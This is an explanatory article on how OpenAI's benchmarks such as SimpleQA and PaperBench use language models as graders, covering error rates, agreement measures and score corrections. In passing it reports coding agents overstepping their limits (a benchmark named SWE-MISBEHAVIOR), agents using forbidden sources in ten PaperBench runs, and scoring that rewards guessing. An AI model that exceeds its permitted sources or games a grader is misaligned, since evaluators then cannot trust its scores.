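# Model-graded scoring in OpenAI's public benchmarks and how the graders were validated

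## What a model grader does and how its errors move a score

In model-graded scoring, one language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, grades the answers of another. The model being tested works through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and the grader reads each answer and decides whether it earns credit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scores several of its public benchmarks this way. Many papers call the grader a judge or an autograder.

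A model grader's mistakes affect the published score. A reader who wants to know how often a model is right therefore needs the grader's error rates. Even a fairly bad grader can show which of two models is better, provided it makes the same errors on both.

### Why free-form answers need a grader

A multiple-choice test needs no model grader, because a short program can compare the chosen letter with the right one. Such a program can't reliably grade free text. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One of the paper's example questions is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer, stored with the question, is Wout Weghorst. A program that demands an exact match would fail a reply that gives his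 name and adds the minutes of his goals, while one that only looks for his name would pass the wrong answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst".

People can tell these replies apart, but they are slow and expensive. RAND, the American research organisation, calls this the main constraint on large-scale evaluation and adds that traditional automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks. The time and expense grow with the length of the work. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found in *PaperBench* that an expert needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt at their benchmark, in which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning research. Most groups could not repeat that for 20 papers, several models and several attempts each.

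### The forms of grading

SimpleQA uses comparison with a reference answer. The grader receives the model's response and the reference answer, and marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. This is the easiest of the grading jobs because the grader only has to judge whether two short texts give the same answer, and doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

Longer work rarely has one right answer, so OpenAI grades it against a rubric, which is a list or tree of weighted criteria. Starace and colleagues wrote their rubrics as trees. The top of each tree is the replication of the whole paper, which is split into smaller and smaller requirements until each one is a criterion that a grader can mark as pass or fail. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these criteria in total. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. For example, if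 a parent has two children with weights 3 and 1, and the attempt passes only the one with weight 3, the parent scores 75%. This calculation is repeated up the tree, and the score at the top is the attempt's score.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, also uses rubrics. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The grader decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the response's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible. Even with a rubric, the grader has to find the relevant evidence, which may be anywhere in a long reply or a folder of code.

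In the remaining form, the grader chooses between two pieces of work. It has no reference answer or rubric, so it has to weigh the qualities of the work itself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks, where format and style count along with accuracy. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one side is preferred. The headline win rates come from human experts, and an experimental model grader serves as a cheaper substitute.

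OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, PaperBench in April 2025, HealthBench in May 2025 (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025), and GDPval later that year. HealthBench Professional, a harder set of clinical tasks, came out in 2026 together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). OpenAI keeps its reference code for SimpleQA and HealthBench in a public repository, *simple-evals*, but stopped adding results for new models there in July 2025.

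### Measuring agreement with people

To check a grader, people mark a sample of the same items, and their verdicts, called human labels, are treated as correct. The grader makes a false pass when it accepts something that is wrong or missing, and a false fail when it rejects something that is right.

The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of items on which the grader and a human give the same verdict. It can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people judge 90 of 100 criteria to be met, a grader that marks every criterion "met" regardless of the response agrees with them 90% of the time.

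Precision and recall separate what raw agreement mixes together. Take the verdict "met". Precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that people also marked "met". Recall is the share of the people's "met" verdicts that the grader found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The grader that always marks "met" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.95, which looks excellent even though the grader never finds a "not met". Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. This grader's F1 for "not met" is 0, which brings its macro F1 down to about 0.47.

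Cohen's kappa takes another route and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. With P_o for observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected if both sides handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions,

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, people mark "met" 90% of the time and the grader marks it 100% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 90%. Observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

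The table compares this grader with one that does read the answers. The second grader wrongly fails 12 of the 90 met criteria and correctly fails 8 of the 10 unmet ones.

| | Always marks "met" | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 86% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.53 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

Raw agreement and F1 for "met" both favour the useless grader.

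Kappa is hard to interpret when one verdict is very rare. If a person and a grader each find one violation in 100 items, but not the same one, they agree on 98 items. The agreement expected by chance is 98.02%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, used Google's Gemini-3-Flash as a grader and reported a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. When violations are rare, a low kappa may mean that the grader is poor or that the sample has too few violations to tell.

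All these measures also depend on whose labels count as the truth. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one member of a panel is easy, so interpreting an agreement figure requires knowing what the grader had to agree with.

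### From grader errors to a wrong score

Calculating how far a score is off requires separate rates for the grader's two kinds of error, not just an agreement figure. Let p be the true pass rate, the share of answers that people would accept. Let a be the false-fail rate, the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and b the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

Passes come from two places. Of the right answers, which make up p of the total, the grader accepts a share 1 − a. Of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − p, it accepts a share b. The measured pass rate m is the sum:

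m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong (a = 5%) and 15% of wrong answers right (b = 15%). A model that is right half the time gets 47.5 points from its right answers and 7.5 from its wrong ones, for a score of 55%. A model that is right 40% of the time gets 38 and 9, for a score of 47%. Both scores are too high, and the weaker model gains more because it has more wrong answers that the grader can mark right.

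Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived the same relation and showed that the measured rate is too high when p is below b / (a + b) and too low when p is above it. With the rates used here, this threshold is 75%. A model with a true rate of 90% would score 87%, while one with a true rate of 10% would score 23%.

So on a hard benchmark, where most answers are wrong, false passes cause most of the error in the score. PaperBench was such a benchmark at its release, when the best agent averaged 21.0%. The formula also applies to PaperBench's rubric trees, because the final score is a weighted average of passes and fails. This assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on heavily and lightly weighted criteria, which may not be true. Fiedler (2026) pointed out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula also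 works for win rates, with p as the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given side.

### What happens to the gap between two models

Suppose the grader has the same a and b for two models with true rates p₁ and p₂. Subtract one measured rate from the other, and the false passes that both models share cancel out:

m₁ − m₂ = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

In the example, 1 − a − b is 0.8, so the true gap of 10 points became a measured gap of 8, with scores of 55% and 47%. When the error rates are the same for both models, the gap shrinks but the better model still scores higher, as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, the grader passes right and wrong answers equally often and the gap disappears. Above 1, the worse model scores higher, though reversing the grader's verdicts would then give better results.

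The factor 1 − a − b is known in medical testing as Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that graders used to compare models should be chosen by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks graders identically. The usual measures, including macro F1, change with the mix of labels in the sample even when the grader's error rates stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of 1,000 items were violations. One grader had higher raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and macro F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but the other had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and would therefore preserve more of any real difference between models. The argument is sound for ranking models by pass rate. It also means that readers of a published validation cannot work out a and b from macro F1 alone, so they cannot use it to tell how much a particular score is inflated.

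All of this rests on equal errors. If the grader's false-fail rate is higher by Δa on model 1 than on model 2, and its false-pass rate higher by Δb, the measured gap becomes

m₁ − m₂ = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂) − Δa·p₁ + Δb(1 − p₁)

where a and b are now the rates on model 2. The last two terms have nothing to do with which model is better. In the running example, the false-fail rate on the stronger model would have to rise from 5% to 21% before both models scored 47%. A grader that lopsided would probably attract notice.

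When two systems are close, much smaller grader errors can reverse their ranking. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a product team that raises its system's true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The grader wrongly fails 10% of the old version's good answers and 13% of the new version's, and wrongly passes 5% of the bad answers from either. The measured pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points, although the true rate rose by 2. Running more test items reduces the random error but not this bias, so the team becomes more confident in the false conclusion that its system got worse.

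Fiedler found that grader errors reversed the ranking of two models in real data. He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders were weak, especially on Gemma's answers, where their J was only 0.09 and 0.18, close to guessing, against 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. The same graders were more accurate on mathematics, where J ran from 0.40 to 0.67, but they still put Gemma about 4 points behind when the two models were practically level.

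### Correcting a score with human labels

If a and b are known, the formula can run backwards:

p = (m − b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 5% and b = 15%, the correction converts a measured score of 55% to the true 50%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to graders, estimating a and b from a sample that people have also marked. The sample has to be fairly large. With a false-pass rate of 30%, a false-fail rate of 10% and a measured score of 30%, they need about 200 human labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, to get an interval 10 points wide for the true rate, even if the benchmark has unlimited questions.

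Labelling answers is expensive, and estimating a and b once for all models reduces the labelling needed, but it can distort comparisons between them. When Fiedler applied the same estimates to every model on the biology questions, Gemma's measured deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0 with one grader and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals too wide to be useful. A different method, PPI++, starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the grader only to make the estimate more precise. It put Gemma ahead, but by roughly 14 points instead of 4.8.

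## Grading short factual answers in SimpleQA

The SimpleQA grader receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns only a letter for one of three labels, with no partial credit. Wei and colleagues describe it only as a version of ChatGPT with a fixed prompt. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, uses GPT-4o as the grader to reproduce their settings. Users have to specify a grader, because by default the tested model grades its own answers.

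### The grading prompt

A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if any part contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges that part. It counts as not attempted if it omits some or all of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it. The prompt illustrates the three labels with responses to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is Malia and Sasha.

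| Response | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "sasha and malia obama" | Correct | Order and capital letters don't matter |
| Malia and Sasha, but the model is unsure and would have to check | Correct | Hedging a complete, right answer costs nothing |
| "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" | Incorrect | Susan contradicts the reference answer |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect | Two of the three guesses are wrong |
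| Names unknown, but he has three children | Incorrect | The number is wrong |
| "Malia" | Incorrect | It reads as a full answer and leaves out Sasha |
| Two children, one called Malia, the other name unknown | Not attempted | It is incomplete, but nothing in it is wrong |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | It contains no answer |

The two responses that name only Malia are the hardest of these to tell apart. Neither contains a false statement, and the only difference is that one includes an admission that it is incomplete.

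A response only needs the part of the reference answer that answers the question. The prompt's example is a question about which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters marry in, for which either the episode number or its title is enough. A response can also leave out obvious details, such as "California" after "San Francisco". Misspelled names are acceptable if they clearly refer to the same person, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung".

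Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. For a reference answer of 120k, the prompt accepts 115k and 124k, which both round to 120k, and rejects 113k. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted because it is too vague to contradict the reference answer. However, another example in the prompt breaks this rule by accepting a height of 1.75 m when the reference answer is 1.73 m. The grader therefore has conflicting instructions for near misses on numeric answers, which make up 15.3% of SimpleQA's answers.

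### How the labels become a score

Let c, i and n be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses. Wei and colleagues define two basic metrics and combine them into an F-score, their harmonic mean:

- overall correct = c / (c + i + n)
- correct given attempted = c / (c + i)
- F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* also suggests a score with a penalty, in which a correct response earns 1 point, a non-attempt earns 0 and an incorrect response loses p points, where the user chooses p. With p = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, which no model in the paper achieved.

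The F-score's denominator counts an incorrect response twice and a non-attempt once, so the choice between these two labels changes the score even though neither earns credit. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, and a grader marks 40 responses correct, 50 incorrect and 10 not attempted. If a new grader moves 10 vague responses from incorrect to not attempted, the F-score rises from 42.1% to 44.4%.

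| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correct | 40% | 40% |
| Correct given attempted | 44.4% | 50% |
| F-score | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Points with p = 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Points with p = 9 | −410 | −320 |

The effect is largest for models that often decline to answer. In the paper, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and left 1.0% unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and left 35.0% unattempted. GPT-4o leads by 9.3 points on overall correct but by 3.4 on the F-score. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Claude is ahead, with −7.2 points per 100 questions against GPT-4o's −22.6. If the grader had wrongly marked a tenth of each model's non-attempts as incorrect, this penalized score would have dropped by 3.5 points for Claude and 0.1 for GPT-4o.

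The metrics also differ in how much they reward guessing. Overall correct always rewards it, since a wrong guess scores the same as a non-attempt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument about right-or-wrong grading in general. The F-score rewards a guess whenever its chance of being right is above roughly half the current F-score, which is a lower threshold than the 50% Wei and colleagues warn about. This is because a guess adds 2 to the denominator of the F-score formula whether it is right or wrong, while a non-attempt adds 1. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore raises its expected score with guesses that are just over 20% likely to be right. If a wrong answer instead loses p points, the threshold is p / (1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9.

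How often a model declines to answer also depends on the wording of the question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models factual questions and told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. They abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". F-scores from runs with different question prompts are therefore hard to compare, even with the same grader.

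### OpenAI's checks of the grader

Wei and colleagues state that they did not formally study the grader's performance. They read 300 responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the grader on two. That is an error rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

The interval covers only random error and assumes that the 300 responses were a random sample within each label. The paper doesn't explain how the authors picked them or which models wrote them. It also omits how many people read each response and whether they could see the grader's label while judging. Readers who can see a label may be more inclined to agree with it.

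The paper also doesn't report which labels the two errors fell under. If both were among the 100 responses marked correct, the error rate for that label is 2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. Even with no errors in 100, the upper limit is 3.6%. The equal split between labels also differs from real results. Only 1% of GPT-4o's responses were non-attempts, so the grader's error rate on GPT-4o's responses depends almost entirely on the other two labels.

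A check of the dataset gives a better estimate of one kind of error. The reference answers came from AI trainers, people OpenAI hired to write questions and answers. Once the dataset was final, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the grader marked 944 of the answers correct and 56 incorrect. Wei and colleagues then examined all 56:

- 15 were false fails.
- 7 were incomplete answers, such as a year when the question asked for a month and year.
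- 6 contradicted the source that the trainer cited.
- 28 came from real problems with the question or its reference answer, such as reputable sources that disagree.

If all 944 answers the grader passed were correct, the trainer gave 959 correct answers and the grader wrongly failed 15 of them. That is a false-fail rate of 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 2.6%. People wrote these answers, but models often write longer responses with more hedging and detail, which could be harder to grade.

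False fails made up 15 of the 56 "incorrect" labels, or 27%. That share is much higher than the two errors in 300 would suggest because the trainer was usually right, so there were few "incorrect" labels for the false fails to be counted against. A model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions right would have about 6 false fails among roughly 600 "incorrect" labels, or 1%.

The authors examined only the answers that failed, so the check does not measure the false-pass rate. From the 28 faulty questions, they estimate that about 3% of the dataset has errors, and they state that this assumes no false passes. If 1% of the 944 passes were false, there would be about 9 more disagreements, and the estimate could rise to 3.7%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the same 3% figure without mentioning the assumption.

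False passes matter most for weak models, as the error formula implies. GPT-4o mini got 8.6% of questions right. A 1% false-pass rate would add about 0.9 points to a score that low, while a 1.6% false-fail rate would subtract only 0.1.

A ChatGPT classifier also helped choose the questions. Two trainers answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues removed the question if the classifier judged that the two answers didn't match. This probably filtered out many questions whose answers are hard for such a model to compare, so the grader's false-fail rate may be lower on SimpleQA than it would be on unfiltered questions. The classifier could also have wrongly matched two different answers and kept a question the trainers disagreed on.

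### Blind checks by other researchers

Two later studies hid the grader's label from the people checking it, and found slightly higher error rates than OpenAI did. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade several datasets, including SimpleQA. Two of the study's authors separately labelled 80 SimpleQA responses, half marked correct by the grader and half marked incorrect. They agreed with each other on all 80 and with the grader on 78. This gives the grader an error rate of 2.5%, with a wide confidence interval of 0.3% to 8.7%, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's.

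Moon used SimpleQA's grading template with an open model, Qwen3-30B, on questions from two older datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. The human labelling was blind to both the grader and the model that wrote the reply, and a Claude model served as a second rater. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. A simple program that looked for the reference answer and its known variants matched them 83.8% of the time. Moon also checked 60 replies on which the grader and the program disagreed, and the grader was right on 86.7% of those. A model that writes many replies of this kind would therefore get a less accurate score.

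### When the grader's own knowledge contradicts the reference answer

The language models used as graders learned many facts in training, and these can interfere when the models compare a response with the reference answer.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders follow the reference answer even when it is wrong. They gave SimpleQA's grading prompt to 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, with questions from four datasets. They prepared two responses to each question, one matching the original reference answer and the other matching a wrong answer swapped in for it. A grader that follows its instructions should accept whichever response matches the reference answer it receives. For example, one question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. If the reference answer is changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, the grader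 should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

Some swaps, as in this example, used a random answer of the same type from another question. Others used a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. The table covers NQ-Open, one of the four datasets, and shows how often graders accepted a response that matched the reference answer.

| Grader | Original reference | Plausible swap | Random swap |
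|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.9% | 96.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.2% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the responses that matched a randomly swapped reference answer. Some graders also made the opposite error. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 35% of the responses that were true but contradicted the swapped reference answer.

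GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen, which both reason before they answer, had few problems. Larger models were not consistently better, and asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning gave mixed results. After random swaps, its accuracy on NQ-Open, counting both matching and non-matching responses, fell by 37.3 points with the standard prompt and by 40.3 with written reasoning. After plausible swaps, written reasoning reduced the loss from 13.0 points to 8.1. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference answer only reduced the random-swap loss to 22.5 points.

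These numbers overstate the problem for SimpleQA, where most reference answers are right and few are absurd. The questions are also obscure, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues found smaller losses when the swapped-in person was little known or the fact changed quickly. But trainers kept a SimpleQA question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong, so an OpenAI model used as the grader may have learned the wrong answer to many questions.

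Another part of the study, closer to this situation, used questions on which the grader's own answer differed from the original reference answer, and changed the reference answer to match the grader's. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference answer. This suggests that a grader can usually follow a reference answer that contradicts its own on questions that are hard for it. Conflicts are more likely to cause errors when the reference answer is wrong and the true answer is well known. The grader may then accept the true answer or reject a response that repeats the mistake. Both judgments are factually correct, but they make the score depend partly on the grader's own answers, so a different grader could give a different result.

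### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) revised both the questions and the grading prompt in *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut the dataset to fewer than a quarter of its original questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keeping one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Removing very similar questions | 2,664 |
| Removing questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 |
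| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Removing ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Removing easy questions | 1,000 |

Haas and colleagues made most of their cuts for reasons unrelated to wrong reference answers. For example, 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. But the step that dealt with ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimated error rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier steps had favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and all three are more likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty. Even so, the result suggests that errors are concentrated among the questions that models fail, where they lower the scores of strong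 models the most.

Choosing questions this way can also put particular models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, which helped select the hard questions, had an F-score 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, while o4-mini's was 2.9 points higher. GPT-4.1 graded both sets.

To find weaknesses in the grading prompt, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each response ten times, using a setting that makes its output more random. They then read the responses whose ten labels varied most. Some added information or corrected an assumption in the question. Others gave a number close to the reference answer, claimed that the information didn't exist, or avoided a direct answer.

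For numeric answers, the new version replaces the rule about significant figures with an accepted range written into each reference answer. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282 and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365, so a response of 8,333 changes from incorrect to correct. Small counts still need an exact match, while medium-sized quantities usually have a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

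The new prompt also limits grading to the part of a response that directly answers the question. A response may mention several candidates if it gives one as its final answer, and the grader then judges that one. Otherwise, it counts as not attempted. The list of guesses about Obama's children, which is incorrect under OpenAI's prompt, is therefore a non-attempt under the new one. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that models don't gain from listing guesses. Their rule makes the label more predictable, but it is more lenient than OpenAI's because a non-attempt lowers the F-score less than a wrong answer does.

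The paper doesn't report how often the grades from either prompt agree with human labels. Its method finds responses that the grader marks inconsistently, but it would miss errors that the grader makes all ten times.

Published scores on SimpleQA Verified don't all use the same metric. Haas and colleagues report the F-score, on which Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are nearly equal, at 28.3% and 28.2%. Claude answered only 19.2% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 27.8%, but left 64.5% unattempted. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* uses Google's grading prompt but reports the percentage correct, and its question prompt instructs models to guess when they are unsure. If the grader confuses "incorrect" with "not attempted", the percentage correct doesn't change.

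## Grading attempts to replicate research in PaperBench

Grading is harder in PaperBench than in SimpleQA because the grader has to check hundreds of criteria per attempt against a folder of code, logs and result files.

### The task and its criteria

The agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code from scratch to repeat its experiments. The 20 papers were spotlight or oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues wrote each paper's grading rubric with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The agent doesn't see the rubric and may not use the original authors' code. Ten of the 646 runs used forbidden sources and received a score of zero.

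Each attempt must include a script called reproduce.sh that runs all the experiments. After the agent finishes, PaperBench copies the attempt to a clean machine and runs the script there, which produces a log and any result files. An agent therefore can't get credit for result files it saved earlier.

The 8,316 criteria are of three types.

| Type | What the grader decides | Example | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
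| Code development | Whether the source code appears to implement something correctly | Code exists to generate a given model's predictions on a given test set | 3,674 |
| Execution | Whether running reproduce.sh carried out a step | The evaluation ran in every setting and recorded the scores | 4,076 |
| Result match | Whether the results agree with the paper's | Removing one part of the method lowers the average score | 566 |

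Replication means matching a paper's results, so a rubric could consist of result match criteria alone. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit, because few attempts get as far as matching results.

A made-up rubric with two parts illustrates how the verdicts become a score. The method has weight 1 and the experiment has weight 3.

| Part | Criterion | Type | Weight within the part | Verdict |
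|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Model architecture | Code development | 4 | Pass |
| Method | Loss function | Code development | 1 | Fail |
| Experiment | Training code | Code development | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment | Training has run | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment | Accuracy agrees with the paper | Result match | 2 | Fail |

The method scores 4/5, or 80%, and the experiment scores 2/4, or 50%. The attempt's score is (1 × 80 + 3 × 50) / 4 = 57.5%.

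How much a grading mistake changes the final score depends on where it falls in the tree. A criterion's share of the final score is its share of its part multiplied by that part's share of the whole. The loss function criterion is worth 1/5 × 1/4, or 5% of the score, so wrongly passing it would raise the total to 62.5%. The accuracy criterion is worth 2/4 × 3/4, or 37.5%, so wrongly passing it would raise the total to 95%.

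PaperBench's rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 criteria, so the average criterion is worth 1.4% of a paper's score in the smallest rubric and 0.05% in the largest. Random grading errors are more likely to average out in a large rubric. Each paper counts equally in the benchmark's final score, whatever the size of its rubric.

### How SimpleJudge reaches a verdict

The code for SimpleJudge, OpenAI's grading program, is in the company's public *Frontier Evals* repository. SimpleJudge can run on different models. For the original published scores, the grader was o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its highest reasoning setting. The Inspect Evals version of PaperBench, which is still in development, supports only OpenAI models as graders. By default it uses a dummy grader that gives every criterion zero, so users have to select the real one.

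SimpleJudge grades each criterion separately. The type of criterion determines which material the grader can see.

| Material | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result files | No | No | Yes |

For code development and execution criteria, the program keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders of installed software. For result match criteria, it keeps documentation and text files likely to contain tables of results, such as CSV files, if they changed after reproduce.sh started.

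SimpleJudge then checks whether these files fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, with 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to spare. If they do, the model receives all of them. Otherwise, the model receives the paper, the criterion and a list of the file names, and ranks the files by relevance. SimpleJudge adds files in that order until it has ten or runs out of space.

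The model ranks files by their file and folder names because it hasn't seen the contents yet. A vaguely named file can therefore be left out even if it contains the relevant function. But the grading prompt states that the grader has all the files and that anything missing counts as a failure, so mistakes in selecting files tend to cause false fails. The risk is greatest for large codebases.

The grading prompt contains the paper, clarifications from its authors, the selected files, the criterion and, as context, some of the criteria that come earlier in the tree. The main text of *PaperBench* describes the prompt as including the whole rubric, but the appendix and the printed prompt have only these earlier criteria. The grader first writes down what a correct solution would look like, then compares this with the files and gives a score of 0 or 1 with its reasons. The prompt includes instructions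 to be strict but to ignore anything outside the criterion.

The grader answers in free text, so another model, GPT-4o, extracts the score and a short explanation and notes whether the score is valid. Starace and colleagues report no error rate for this step.

Grading one attempt takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, which costs about $66 with o3-mini. The average rubric has 416 criteria, so the model processes roughly 120,000 input tokens for each criterion.

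### JudgeEval, OpenAI's test of the grader

Starace and colleagues tested SimpleJudge on JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from a separate development set. Some started from scratch and others from the original authors' code, which is often incomplete or has bugs. The team labeled every criterion by hand and compared five models' grades with these labels.

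| Grader | F1 | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini because it nearly matched o1 at 8% of the cost. Both did worst on code development, probably because it is hard to tell whether code is correct without running it. Result match criteria, by contrast, usually only require comparing a few numbers or trends with the paper.

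The F1 figures are macro-averages, which the paper describes as averages across papers. The same table gives o3-mini a recall of 0.83. If this is the average of the recall for "met" and "not met", the false-fail and false-pass rates average 17%, but one could be much higher than the other.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report confidence intervals, how many replications or criteria JudgeEval contains, how many people marked each criterion, or how often those people agreed. With only five papers, the uncertainty could be large even if there are thousands of criteria, because errors within an attempt are related. If the grader misses one important file, for example, it may wrongly fail every criterion that depends on it.

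The human labels may also contain errors. When comparing costs, PaperBench assumes that human experts are perfectly accurate and take 12 hours per paper at $100 an hour. For a rubric of average size, 12 hours allows less than two minutes per criterion. Elsewhere, PaperBench says that grading one attempt takes tens of hours.

Later studies of similar grading tasks did measure human agreement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 verdicts on single criteria, 843 of them about the work of coding agents. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then settled the disagreements. On the coding tasks, people averaged 90.5% balanced accuracy against the final labels, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. The comparison favours people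 somewhat because the final labels are based on the ones they gave.

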